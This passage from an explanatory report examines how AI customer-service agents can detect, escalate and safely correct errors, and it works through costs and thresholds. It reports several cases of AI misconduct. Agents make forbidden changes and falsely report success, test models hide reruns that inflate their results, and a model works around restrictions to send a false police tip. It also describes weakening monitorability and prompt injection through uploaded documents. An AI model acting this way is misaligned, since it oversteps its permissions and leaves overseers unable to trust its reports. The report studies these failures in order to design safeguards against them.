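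The decision does not bind other courts, and it is a limited precedent for AI agents that act on accounts. Moffatt won because he had relied on the chatbot's statement and lost money. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that it has cancelled her debt, she may have no such claim until she suffers a loss. The tribunal also considered only what the chatbot wrote, and did not have to decide when a company must undo an automated agent's actions. A company would be unwise to assume that the law is more lenient about actions than statements, since it chooses the agent's permissions as well as its words.

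The US Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 may be the best model in private services for putting a disputed charge on hold. A credit card customer who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days of the bill can withhold the disputed amount. The card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. Until then it may not try to collect that amount or report it as overdue, but the customer still has to pay the rest of the bill. A utility could adopt the same rule for disputed meter readings and let the first person who answers the phone start the hold.

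## How an AI agent can tell that it has probably made an error

If an AI agent wrongly tells a customer that it has cancelled her debt, she has no reason to complain until the next reminder arrives. Until then, a legal right to human review won't help her, because she doesn't know she needs it. Whether anyone finds the error sooner depends on the agent and the software around it.

Suppose the agency in the €1,140 case replaces its call handler with an AI agent that can read tax records, cancel debts, send refunds and write to customers. The agent can make four main kinds of error, and each leaves a different signal.

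| Error | Example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The agent opens the record of someone with a similar name | The tax number in the record differs from the one in the employer's letter |
| Misapplied rule | The agent counts an exempt allowance as wages | A benefits calculator gives a different amount for the same facts |
| Unintended or duplicated action | The payment system is slow to reply, so the agent sends a €200 refund twice | The payment log shows two refunds for one request |
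| Promise the organisation will not honour | The agent tells the woman it will waive her late fee, which only a supervisor may do | No record or policy supports the promise |

Air Canada's chatbot made the last kind of error, and the signal was that the page it linked to contradicted its answer.

Customers will not report every error. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a test at Microsoft in which a simulated traveller asked to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. The policy required a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller that the change was done. A real traveller would have been satisfied, so the missing approval was the only sign of an error. In another test, an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet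 room, but the field for special requests was still empty, and the traveller would have found out at the hotel.

### How often agents fail at service tasks

Researchers measure such errors with simulated customers. In tau-bench, the best-known test of this kind, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while using software tools to change a database. *CAST* (2026) reports that the retail part has 115 tasks, such as returns and address changes, and a database of 1,000 orders. Tau-bench also has an airline part, and its successor, tau2-bench, adds telecom support, where the customer has to carry out some steps. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), an agent passes a tau2-bench task only if the final database is right and the conversation meets the task's stated requirements.

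High scores on these tests can mislead. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In some tasks the customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, so leaving the database unchanged counts as a correct refusal. Researchers have since revised the benchmark, but *J-tau* (2026) finds that it still contains unsolvable tasks and that its method of combining scores overstates some models' performance.

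*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, August 2026) reports a stricter test of 18 models on 507 tasks from shops, hotels, car insurance and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and programs checked the final records for wrong, missing and extra changes. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 66.50% of single attempts, but it completed only 47.53% of the tasks correctly all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, a model with downloadable weights, the figures were 57.37% and 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of attempts, compared with 65.36% for the older GPT-5.4, so an organisation can't assume that a newer model will make fewer errors.

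These tasks need about four to nine actions each, and many real enquiries are simpler. How the agents failed matters more here than how often. In about 80% of failures, averaged over 14 models, the main problem was the agent's failure to recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or a failed search. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the tool worked but the agent changed the wrong record or entered the wrong status, sometimes while reporting success.

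Error messages from tools are easy to detect, and the software should never let an agent report success while one remains unresolved. But many failed attempts made valid changes to the records and ended without an error, so a search for error messages would miss them.

### Checking the result against the account record

A check is independent of a mistake if the cause of the mistake would not also make the check wrong. Comparing the agent's actions and promises with the account record is a nearly independent check.

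1. Before acting, the agent records the change it intends: the account, the amount, the reason, and what should stay the same.
2. It sends the refund with a reference number that the payment system will accept only once, so a retry cannot pay twice.
3. It reads the account again from the database instead of relying on the tool's reply.
4. An ordinary program compares the account before and after with the intended change, and flags anything wrong, missing or extra.
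5. Before the agent's message goes out, the software matches each promise in it to an entry in the records or a clause in the policy.

Steps 1 to 4 would catch the double refund, and step 5 would catch the empty field for special requests. To catch the hotel refund, the program must also check that the manager's approval exists. Without that check, the agent would have recorded the forbidden change as its intention and then confirmed that it had made the change as intended.

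Step 5 is the hardest to automate because a program has to recognise a promise in ordinary language. Benchmark scores are weak evidence that agents avoid false promises. Li and colleagues examined the final message in only 30 of the 507 tasks. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that tau2-bench's airline and retail parts check the conversation for whether the agent conveyed all the essential information, so an agent could pass that check and still add a promise of its own.

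An agent can't find an error in the record by checking a decision against that same record. In the €1,140 case, the woman's file already contained the wages of someone with a similar name, so an agent that checked the debt against the file would have confirmed it. To find this kind of error, the agent has to compare the record with something from outside the agency's system, such as the employer's letter or today's meter display.

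### Rerunning the case

The software can also give the agent the same case several times and compare the answers. The reruns must use a copy of the system in which nothing takes effect, so that they don't duplicate real actions. If four runs cancel a debt and one confirms it, the disagreement is a reason to check the case again.

Rerunning a task catches random slips, which even very capable models make. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped into families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants.

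Models make mistakes more often on these questions than they usually would, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. The questions also involve no tools or records. Still, 73% of the wrong answers came from reading images, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. An agent that reads a customer's photo of an electricity meter should therefore ask the customer to type the number as well.

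An agent that reruns a case may repeat its original mistake, because every run uses the same model, policy text and records. If the policy text is out of date, every run will apply the old rule and the answers will match. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that repeated failure is common. On the tasks that Claude Opus 5 did not complete correctly all 20 times, it succeeded in only about 36% of attempts on average, so taking the majority answer would often have made the error look more certain. Qwen3.8-27B failed every attempt at about 11% of the tasks.

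Five runs also cost about five times as much as one. An organisation can save money by rerunning only the harder cases. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes these as cases with linked goals, conditional instructions, customer confirmations or changes to records.

### Stated confidence and its calibration

An agent can attach a probability to each decision, such as 95% that a person owes nothing. The probability is useful only if the agent is well calibrated, so that about 95 of every 100 decisions it makes with 95% confidence are correct. To test this, an agency needs past cases in which experts have established the right outcome.

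1. Run the agent on those cases and record its confidence in each decision.
2. Group the decisions by stated confidence, for instance 90–94% and 95–99%.
3. Count how many in each group were right.
4. Use the counted figure in place of the stated one when deciding which cases to flag.

Suppose the agent states 95% confidence in 1,000 of the cases and gets 880 right. It has made 120 errors instead of the 50 expected at that confidence level, so the agency should treat its "95%" as 88%. The agency has to repeat the count for each new model and each major change in the rules.

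Good calibration is not enough to find errors. An agent that is right in 98% of cases and states 98% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 2% are wrong. Its confidence must also be lower in the cases it gets wrong, which the agency can check by comparing the agent's confidence in correct and incorrect decisions.

Scale AI, which helped create a test of expert academic questions called Humanity's Last Exam, reports that frontier models "systematically exhibit uncalibrated overconfidence" on it. Models still did badly on the exam when that was written, and a model can be overconfident about obscure science yet well calibrated on meter readings. The finding is therefore a reason to measure calibration in the service itself rather than infer it from the exam. This measurement matters because, according to scientists at Lawrence Livermore National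 Laboratory quoted in a newsletter by Clark, a confident wrong number is worse than honest uncertainty, since nobody who receives it can tell that it is wrong.

An AI agent's stated confidence in a decision is hardly independent of any mistake behind it, because the same model produces both the decision and the confidence estimate from the same information. For example, an agent that has opened the wrong person's file may still be very confident in a decision based on it.

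### A second model or a fixed rule as checker

A fixed rule is ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input. It can block a refund larger than the original payment, or recalculate a benefit from the recorded income. It does not have the language model's weaknesses, so it is a strong check on whether the model has misapplied a rule.

Language models still make errors when they calculate taxes and benefits. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) asked 46 models to work out these amounts for 100 American households and compared their answers with the output of PolicyEngine's own rule-based software. At the end of September 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Sol, had an exact-match score of 95.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 93.7%. An agency that already has a reliable calculator should have the agent collect the facts and use the calculator for the sums.

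A calculator gives wrong results if its rules or inputs are wrong. Robodebt's software would have confirmed every averaged debt, because averaging was its rule, and an agent that enters the wrong wages will get the wrong benefit even if the calculator works correctly. Permission checks have a similar limit. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes a benchmark in which software checks, before each action, that the agent is allowed to use the tool and has given it acceptable inputs. A refund to the wrong customer can pass both checks.

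A second language model can judge things that fixed rules can't, such as whether a letter supports a claim. How much it adds depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If GPT-6 Sol's score means that it gets 5% of amounts wrong, and Claude Opus 5.5 gets 6.3% wrong, two extremes are possible:

- If their errors have nothing to do with each other, both are wrong on 5% × 6.3%, or about 0.3% of amounts. Comparing them would expose almost all of GPT-6 Sol's errors.
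- If both fail on the same difficult rules, both could be wrong on as many as 5% of amounts. If they also gave the same wrong figures, comparing them would expose none.

The two scores don't show which is closer to the truth, so the agency has to count shared errors on cases with known answers. It can also make the checker more independent by using a model from another company and by giving it the evidence without the agent's conclusion. A human signer should likewise read the evidence before the conclusion.

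### The customer's objection

The customer often has the most independent evidence. She knows firsthand when her job ended, and that knowledge doesn't depend on the agency's records or the agent's reading of them. An objection is a useful signal when it contains a fact that the agent has not yet used. If she writes that she stopped work in February, the agent can check whether the disputed wages fall after February and whether the tax number on them matches hers.

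Agents should be wary of treating a customer's insistence as evidence of an error. A customer who says "that's wrong" five times has raised only one objection, and an agent that gives in the fifth time will cancel valid debts for persistent people. Li and colleagues' tests don't measure how well agents resist this pressure, because the simulated customers cooperated and never changed their goals.

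A customer's silence is weak evidence that a decision was right. Most people in the Robodebt pilots did not respond, and customers rarely complain about an error in their favour. Customers can also object only to what they can see, so the letter or message should state the facts the agent relied on.

### Asking the agent about its own work

An organisation can ask the agent to check its own work. This is not a very independent check, and models may be worse at finding mistakes in their own work than the same mistakes elsewhere. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui planted errors in the output of 14 language models. The models often corrected an error in a user's message but missed the identical error in their own text, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could correct many of these errors when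 prompted. The tested models lacked the training in step-by-step reasoning that current agents have, and the 64.5% figure is probably too high for newer models.

An agent that admits the faults it knows about may still miss others. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes training GPT-5 Thinking to report its own failings after answering. The reward for this "confession" depended only on its honesty, so admitting a fault did not lower the score for the answer. When the model had lied or left out a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training improved its honesty modestly. The method could help with the hotel booking, where the policy was in front of the agent, but would help much less with an agent that had opened the wrong woman's file without noticing.

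Without such training, an agent can describe problems in its working notes but leave them out of its summary. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a better way of training a model. Both struggled and reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although the transcripts show they had recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

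Results from two models on one research task are weak evidence about customer service, where the right answer is usually clearer. But the incentive may be similar, because an agency that judges its agent by the share of cases it reports as resolved rewards it for reporting a case as resolved whether or not it is.

Anyone who investigated Fable 5's results could find the truth in its transcript, and many agents write out their reasoning before they act. But this evidence is becoming less dependable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

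This is partly because models need to write down less. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out of their reasoning content they are told to omit, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

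Checking whether a tax number matches takes far less than 40 minutes of thought, so an agent could get it wrong without leaving any trace in its reasoning. A reviewer who finds an admission of error there should act on it, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the decision was right. The payment log is better evidence, because the payment system writes it and the agent can't edit it.

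### How many flags are false alarms

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an agent decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% wrong. A detector that catches 80% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly flags 5% of the right ones would flag 160 wrong decisions and 490 right ones.

- Wrong decisions: 10,000 × 2% = 200. The detector flags 200 × 80% = 160 and misses 40.
- Right decisions: 10,000 − 200 = 9,800. The detector flags 9,800 × 5% = 490.
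- Total flags: 160 + 490 = 650, of which 160, or about 25%, are real errors.

Three out of four flags are therefore false. If the agent automatically reversed every flagged decision, it would correct 160 errors but create 490 new ones, and correct decisions would fall from 9,800 to 9,470. A flag is a reason to check a decision before anyone relies on it, and what the agent should do during that check depends on how much harm an error would do.

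The checks may still be worth the staff time. If staff need ten minutes per flag, 650 flags take about 108 hours, or roughly 41 minutes for each real error found. That is reasonable for catching a false debt of €1,140 but too long for a misspelt street name. The share of flags that point to real errors also falls as the agent improves. If only 0.5% of decisions were wrong, the same detector would raise about 538 flags, of which 40 would be real errors. Staff who find nothing wrong in 12 of every 13 cases may stop looking carefully.

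Adding a second detector helps, provided that it is independent. The table assumes two detectors with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are unrelated.

| When the software raises a flag | Flags | Real errors among them | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector objects | 650 | 160 (25%) | 40 |
| Either of two detectors objects | About 1,148 | 192 (17%) | 8 |
| Both detectors object | About 153 | 128 (84%) | 72 |

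An agency might use the "either" rule for payments that are hard to recover and the "both" rule for trivial corrections. But if the second detector is the same model run again, it may miss the same 40 errors and raise the same 490 false alarms. The agency would then pay for a second check without improving on the results in the first row.

An agent can detect some kinds of error with almost no outside help. A program that compares the payment log with the agent's intended action will reliably find duplicate refunds, and a calculator will find most wrong sums. These checks are quick enough to run on every case. They cannot find an error that the agent, the record and the rule all share, such as a debt calculated from someone else's wages or a policy that nobody updated after the law changed. To find those errors, the service depends on customers' objections and on staff with access to outside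 evidence.

The share of cases the agent flags also doesn't measure how often it is wrong. In the example, it flags 6.5% of cases but gets only 2% wrong. Checking every flag would confirm 160 errors, or 1.6% of all cases, but miss the 40 that looked like correct decisions. Those 40 are among 9,350 unflagged cases, so an outside reviewer who opened unflagged files at random would find, on average, one error in every 234.

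## When an AI agent should continue, pause, correct or hand over

An AI agent that detects a possible error can continue, pause the decision, correct the mistake itself or hand the case to a person. Most possible errors turn out to be false alarms, so sending them all to staff would be wasteful, but some real errors could leave a family without electricity. Whether to hand over a case depends on how likely the error is, how much harm it would do, and whether the person who receives the case can fix it.

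### When a review costs less than the error

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action stands, e the cost of a review, and m the chance that an error survives the review.

- If the agent continues, the expected loss is p × L.
- If it escalates, the organisation pays e and some errors still get through, so the expected cost is e + p × L × m.

Escalation is cheaper when the second figure is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

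p × L × (1 − m) > e

Suppose an energy company's agent is about to disconnect a home. A review costs £12 in staff time, a wrongful disconnection does £800 of harm, and reviewers catch three quarters of errors. The agent should escalate if the probability that the disconnection is wrong is above 12 ÷ (800 × 0.75), or 2%. For a £20 late fee, the threshold is 12 ÷ (20 × 0.75), or 80%.

| Action and reviewer | L | e | m | Escalate when p is above |
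|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection, ordinary review | £800 | £12 | 0.25 | 2% |
| Disconnection, review that costs three times as much | £800 | £36 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Disconnection, hurried reviewer who misses nine errors in ten | £800 | £12 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Disconnection, reviewer who can only add notes | £800 | £12 | 1 | Never |
| Late fee, ordinary review | £20 | £12 | 0.25 | 80% |

If the reviewer cannot override the decision, m is 1 and the left side of the formula is zero, so escalation is worthless even when the agent is certain of the error. The company should send such cases to someone who can override the decision, even if that costs more, and should not let an agent disconnect anyone until such a person is in place. A specialist who costs £30 and misses one error in ten gives a threshold of about 4%.

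A review can also come too late. If 60% of reviews finish only after the power has gone off, the ordinary reviewer prevents only 75% × 40%, or 30%, of wrongful disconnections. That makes m 0.7 and raises the threshold to 5%. Delaying disconnection until the review is finished brings the threshold back to 2%.

The 80% threshold for the late fee can lead the agent to charge a fee that is probably wrong, because the formula compares only two options and leaves out dropping the fee. Dropping it costs the company £20 if the fee was right, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × £20. At p = 50%, charging the fee and dropping it both have an expected cost of £10, while a review costs £14.50. A review is never the cheapest choice for a fee this small. If the agent has permission to waive fees, it should charge this one when p is below 50% and drop it when p is higher. Asking the customer a question may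 be cheaper still, if the answer would settle the matter.

The theory behind this is older than AI agents. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, showed when such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing. The threshold depends on how harmful a rejection is compared with a mistake. Later research on "learning to defer" also considered the expert who receives the rejected case. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) explains that these methods train the model and its rule for deferring together. In the paper's method, a language model can call on a stronger one partway through its answer, so it does not have to decide at the start.

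*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. It proves that a well-calibrated agent should escalate when its chance of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. This is the formula above with m set to zero, because the paper defines the human's answer as the correct one. That assumption works for predicting what a person would decide, but it would be a poor one for a call centre where staff can see errors but not correct them.

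### Who sets the numbers

An AI agent's estimate of its own accuracy is unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. These choices implied that the models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

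The models also differed widely in how much risk they took. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano mostly escalated until accuracy reached 91%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold for acting.

Telling a model how bad errors are did not reliably help. When researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, it made the better choice by that measure in 63.9% of cases, compared with 62.0% before. Letting it reason at length as well raised this to 78.8%. Training it to write out the calculation raised it to almost 100% when the prompt included the accuracy figure it needed. Without that figure, the trained model made up its own and got about 84% right. The models tested were mostly small, and the best current ones may do better, but a company would have to test that for each model it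 uses.

Ordinary software can do the multiplication, but it needs a reliable p. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) notes that a model's raw uncertainty scores require explicit calibration before they can offer any guarantee. An organisation can avoid much of this problem by measuring error rates for each type of action. If outside checks find that 3% of planned disconnections are wrong, every disconnection exceeds the 2% threshold, and the software should send them all to a person. The agent can then request extra reviews when it is uncertain, but it can't cancel any that the software requires.

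The loss L can be distorted in a different way, because the customer bears it while the organisation pays for the review. Suppose a wrongful disconnection costs the company £40 in complaint handling. If the company counts only that cost as L, its threshold rises from 2% to 40%. The team that pays for reviews should therefore not set L alone. A regulator could set it, or the company could publish its figures. The loss also varies between households, and the agent may not know how. A household with a newborn baby or medical equipment can lose far more than £800, so the figure for disconnections should reflect the worst cases the company can reasonably expect.

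Queues raise e, because each new case makes the others wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies deferral to experts who already have a backlog. In the simplest queueing model, if staff can review ten cases an hour and five arrive each hour, a case takes 12 minutes on average, including the wait. If nine arrive each hour, the average is an hour. As e rises, the formula favors fewer escalations, which is sensible for late fees. But a company could cut its review team until an agent following the formula disconnected people without a check. For serious harms, the company should fix the threshold in advance and respond to a long queue by adding staff or postponing disconnections.

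### What an agent should do when a rule blocks the task

Sometimes an agent identifies an error but lacks permission to stop its effects. Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026 that covers such situations. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail the task rather than work around the rules. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page document should guide the development of Microsoft's models in 2027 and beyond. The company had not yet used the draft in training.

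Suppose an agent finds that a man's debt is probably false but has no permission to place a hold. It could change his address so that the reminders don't reach him, or record him as dead to stop collection. Either would put false information into records that other decisions depend on, and an agency that believes he is dead will also end his benefits. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent leaves the records alone and reports that it cannot stop the collection.

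Good employees sometimes work around rules to help people. Doctors at American veterans' hospitals got patients outpatient care by listing them as awaiting admission. An agent could help customers in similar ways, which the strict rule would prevent. However, the doctors' workaround also hid how many veterans needed outpatient care, and an agent can repeat a workaround across thousands of accounts before anyone notices. It is better for the agent to say openly that it cannot complete the task, provided that someone with override authority then receives the case. Otherwise the man with the false debt will be stuck, like the woman whose call handler could only add a note.

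#### The false police tip

AI models do not reliably stop when a rule blocks them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic called most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

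In one case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model used a form on the Philadelphia police website to send a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They found that the tip had been marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

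Anthropic considers the real-world effects of these cases minimal, and the false tip came from an automated test, so it is weak evidence of how often a customer service agent would do something similar. But it does show a weakness in the common practice of limiting agents with a list of forbidden actions. Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Such a list does not cover actions its writers overlooked. A public service should instead list the actions an agent may take and have the software block everything else.

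The delay matters as much as the action, because the agent no longer controls a tip once it has reached the police. The only useful remedy was to tell the police quickly, which Anthropic couldn't do until it found out. Two of Anthropic's controls don't depend on the model deciding to stop. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster control for models that try to break out of a test environment, in which a separate program detects the attempt, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

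Government guidance is more general. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, asks organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval. The US memorandum M-25-21 asks federal agencies to give high-impact AI a fail-safe where practicable, but lets the agencies decide how to design it.

### Should agents repair their own mistakes?

An agent that has sent the same letter twice or refunded £30 to the wrong order can often correct the mistake within seconds. The customer doesn't have to wait, and staff can spend their time on harder cases.

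However, the agent may be wrong that it made an error. Whatever caused its first mistake may also affect the repair. For example, an agent that has opened the wrong person's file may make its correction in that file too. A repair can also hide what happened. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes case studies of agents that alter records, hide a change to code, mislabel a transcript or coach a person who is standing in for someone else. The case studies do not show how often an agent in a benefits office would do such things, but they are a good reason to keep the log of an agent's actions where the agent cannot edit it.

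Handing every suspected error to a person avoids these risks and makes it clear who is responsible, but it wastes money on trivial errors. Suppose an agent flags 1,000 possible slips a week, and 700 of them could cost someone £5 each at most. Reviewing those 700 at £12 each costs £8,400 to prevent losses of no more than £3,500. It also makes someone facing disconnection wait longer for a review.

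A better rule considers whether someone can undo the correction and who gains from it.

| Correction | Can someone undo it? | Who gains | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a duplicate notice it sent itself | Yes, by reissuing the notice | The customer | Correct it and log the change |
| Refund £30 taken twice, to the account it came from | Usually, by charging the customer again | The customer | Correct it, within a limit |
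| Refund £900 to a new bank account | Probably not | Whoever owns the account | Hand it over |
| Add a forgotten £60 charge to a bill | On paper, but the customer may already have missed the rent | The company | Hand it over, and let the customer reply first |
| Delete a failed action from its log | No | Nobody outside the service; the agent's results look better | Never do it |

The fourth row treats the customer's gains and losses differently. An energy company may consider this unfair, since it has the same claim to a correct bill as its customer, but it can wait a week for £60 much more easily than a poor household can find the money. A company that lets its agent add charges without review also has little reason to look for errors in its own favour.

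An organisation can set a money limit for the agent's own corrections in the same way as for staff. If 2% of the agent's corrections are wrong, a £12 review with m = 0.25 is worthwhile for corrections above £800 (12 ÷ (0.02 × 0.75)). If 5% are wrong, the limit falls to £320. These limits need not match those for staff, because agents and staff make different errors.

An agent needs a daily cap on corrections as well as a limit on each case. An employee who misunderstands a rule may make the same mistake a few dozen times before a colleague notices. An agent could make it 3,000 times overnight, which at £800 each comes to £2.4 million. The cap might be 50 corrections or £5,000 in total, after which the agent stops correcting and alerts a person. The software has to enforce both limits, since an agent that has misread one rule may misread its limits as well.

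### A procedure for a suspected error

In a hypothetical case, a man receives £260 too much in benefits in May. The agency's AI agent sends him a debt notice on 1 June. The mailing system is slow to confirm, so the agent sends the notice again, and the ledger records a second debt. His account now shows a debt of £520. On 15 June the agency deducts £40 from his benefit for each debt.

The next day, a routine check finds two notices with the same amount and the same calculation number. He could owe two debts of £260, but they would normally have different calculation numbers, so the agency's records put the chance of a duplicate at 95%. The agent has permission to place a hold for 28 days and to withdraw notices that it issued itself. It cannot make refunds. It should take these steps:

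1. Stop further action. The agent sends nothing more about either debt and does not retry the failed step. A retry caused the problem, and each new action would make it harder for staff to work out what happened.

2. Place a hold if it has permission. The agent suspends deductions for the second debt only, because the first £260 is genuine. Without a hold, the man could lose another £40 before anyone reads the case. An agent that cannot place holds should send the case at once to someone who can, marked with the date of the next deduction.

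3. Tell the person plainly. The message gives the numbers of both notices, says that the second is probably a duplicate, and explains that deductions for it have stopped. It adds that staff will decide about the £40 already taken. The agent doesn't promise a refund, since it has no power to make one. If the man hears nothing, he may borrow money to pay a debt that doesn't exist. Where someone outside the organisation has received false information, as the Philadelphia police did, they need to know too.

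4. Preserve the record. Before changing anything, the agent saves both notices, the mailing log and the ledger entries as they stand. Otherwise its own repair could destroy the evidence that staff need to judge whether the repair was right. It adds new entries and never edits old ones.

5. Correct only what is reversible and within its authority. The agent withdraws the second notice, which cancels the second debt. It issued that notice itself, the man gains from the change, and staff could reissue it within minutes if there turn out to be two debts after all.

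6. Hand over the rest. The £40 refund goes to an employee who can pay it. By the formula, this is clearly worth a £12 review, because 95% × £40 × 0.75 is £28.50. The system owner needs to hear that the ledger accepted two debts with one calculation number. Until someone accepts each part, the agent's team remains responsible for it.

7. Confirm the outcome. After the next deduction date, the agent reads the account again to see that only £40 has gone out and that the refund has arrived. A recorded pause did not stop the Robodebt collection calls, so a note that says "on hold" proves little. If the money is still missing, the agent reopens the case. If all is well, it tells the man that the matter is closed.

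The agent should do less when the evidence is weaker. If the two notices had different calculation numbers, the equal amounts might be a coincidence. The agent could still place the hold, tell the man it was checking, and hand the case to staff, but it should leave the second notice in place until they decide what to do with it.

The agent should not message customers about every suspected error, because false alarms would frighten them for no reason and teach them to ignore later messages. If a check will take ten minutes and nothing has reached the customer yet, the agent can finish the check first. Once the customer has received a wrong notice, lost money or been given a deadline, the agent should tell them about the suspected error without waiting to confirm it.

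### Could agents or customers misuse the power to pause?

Customers will try to exploit an AI agent's ability to pause an agency's decisions. They can invent disputes, as they might with staff, or upload a letter containing hidden instructions for the agent to suspend their debt. Some of these instructions will work, because language models can treat text in a document as a command.

A wrongly placed hold usually costs little, which is why the table of staff authority lets any frontline employee place one. Even if a 28-day delay made 2% of £800 debts impossible to collect, each hold would cost only about £18, including interest. A customer who tricked an agent into cancelling the debt would cost the company the full £800, so agents should have more freedom to place holds than to make corrections.

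The software can apply the same limits to the AI agent as to staff on how large a hold can be and how often it can be repeated. It can also count holds by customer and by reason. Text in an uploaded document should never be able to change these limits.

Some holds harm other people, so an agent should not have the authority to place them. For example, pausing the collection of child maintenance delays money that the other parent may need for food. An agent also should not suspend a benefit while it checks a claim, because the claimant loses that money at once.

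A harder objection is that an agent might pause decisions because it disagrees with the policy behind them. An agent trained to avoid harm could start to treat every disconnection as a mistake. Elected governments and regulators decide when a company may disconnect people, and an agent should not be able to reverse that through thousands of separate holds. Each hold should therefore name a specific fact or rule that the decision appears to get wrong, such as a meter number that doesn't match the bill. Staff can check a sample, and if most of the reasons are disagreements with the policy, the organisation should withdraw the agent's permission to pause decisions until it has fixed the agent.

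Even if required to name a fact, an agent could have acted against Robodebt by citing a payslip on file that contradicted an averaged income figure and placing a hold. With so many averaged debts, it might have reached a daily cap on holds within minutes. If the agent then went back to issuing debts, the cap would let the faulty process continue. When an agent reaches its cap, it should stop issuing decisions of the kind it has flagged and alert someone who can decide whether the process may continue.

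## Getting an error to someone who can fix it, and stopping the process when errors repeat

Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. Carers who phone about it reach a contractor, G4S. Its call handlers can change an address, but they can't suspend a payment or transfer the caller to a caseworker, so they fill in a form. If the form is missing information, a caseworker has to phone the carer and ask again.

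The *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025), written for the government, reports a 48-hour target for calling back vulnerable carers and those whose payments have stopped, but no target for anyone else. It also describes recordings in which one team sent carers back to the team that had just referred them.

### The handover record

A handover record should let the next person act without starting again. For the man whose £260 debt an AI agent entered twice, the refund record might look like this.

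| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was decided | Two debts of £260, both dated 1 June. The agency deducted £40 for each on 15 June. |
| What may be wrong, and why | The second debt is probably a duplicate, because both notices have the same calculation number. No member of staff has confirmed this. |
| What would show that it is right | A second overpayment with its own calculation. The ledger shows none. |
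| What has changed | The agent withdrew the second notice on 16 June. |
| What is on hold | Deductions for the second debt, until 14 July. Deductions for the first debt continue, with the next on 29 June. |
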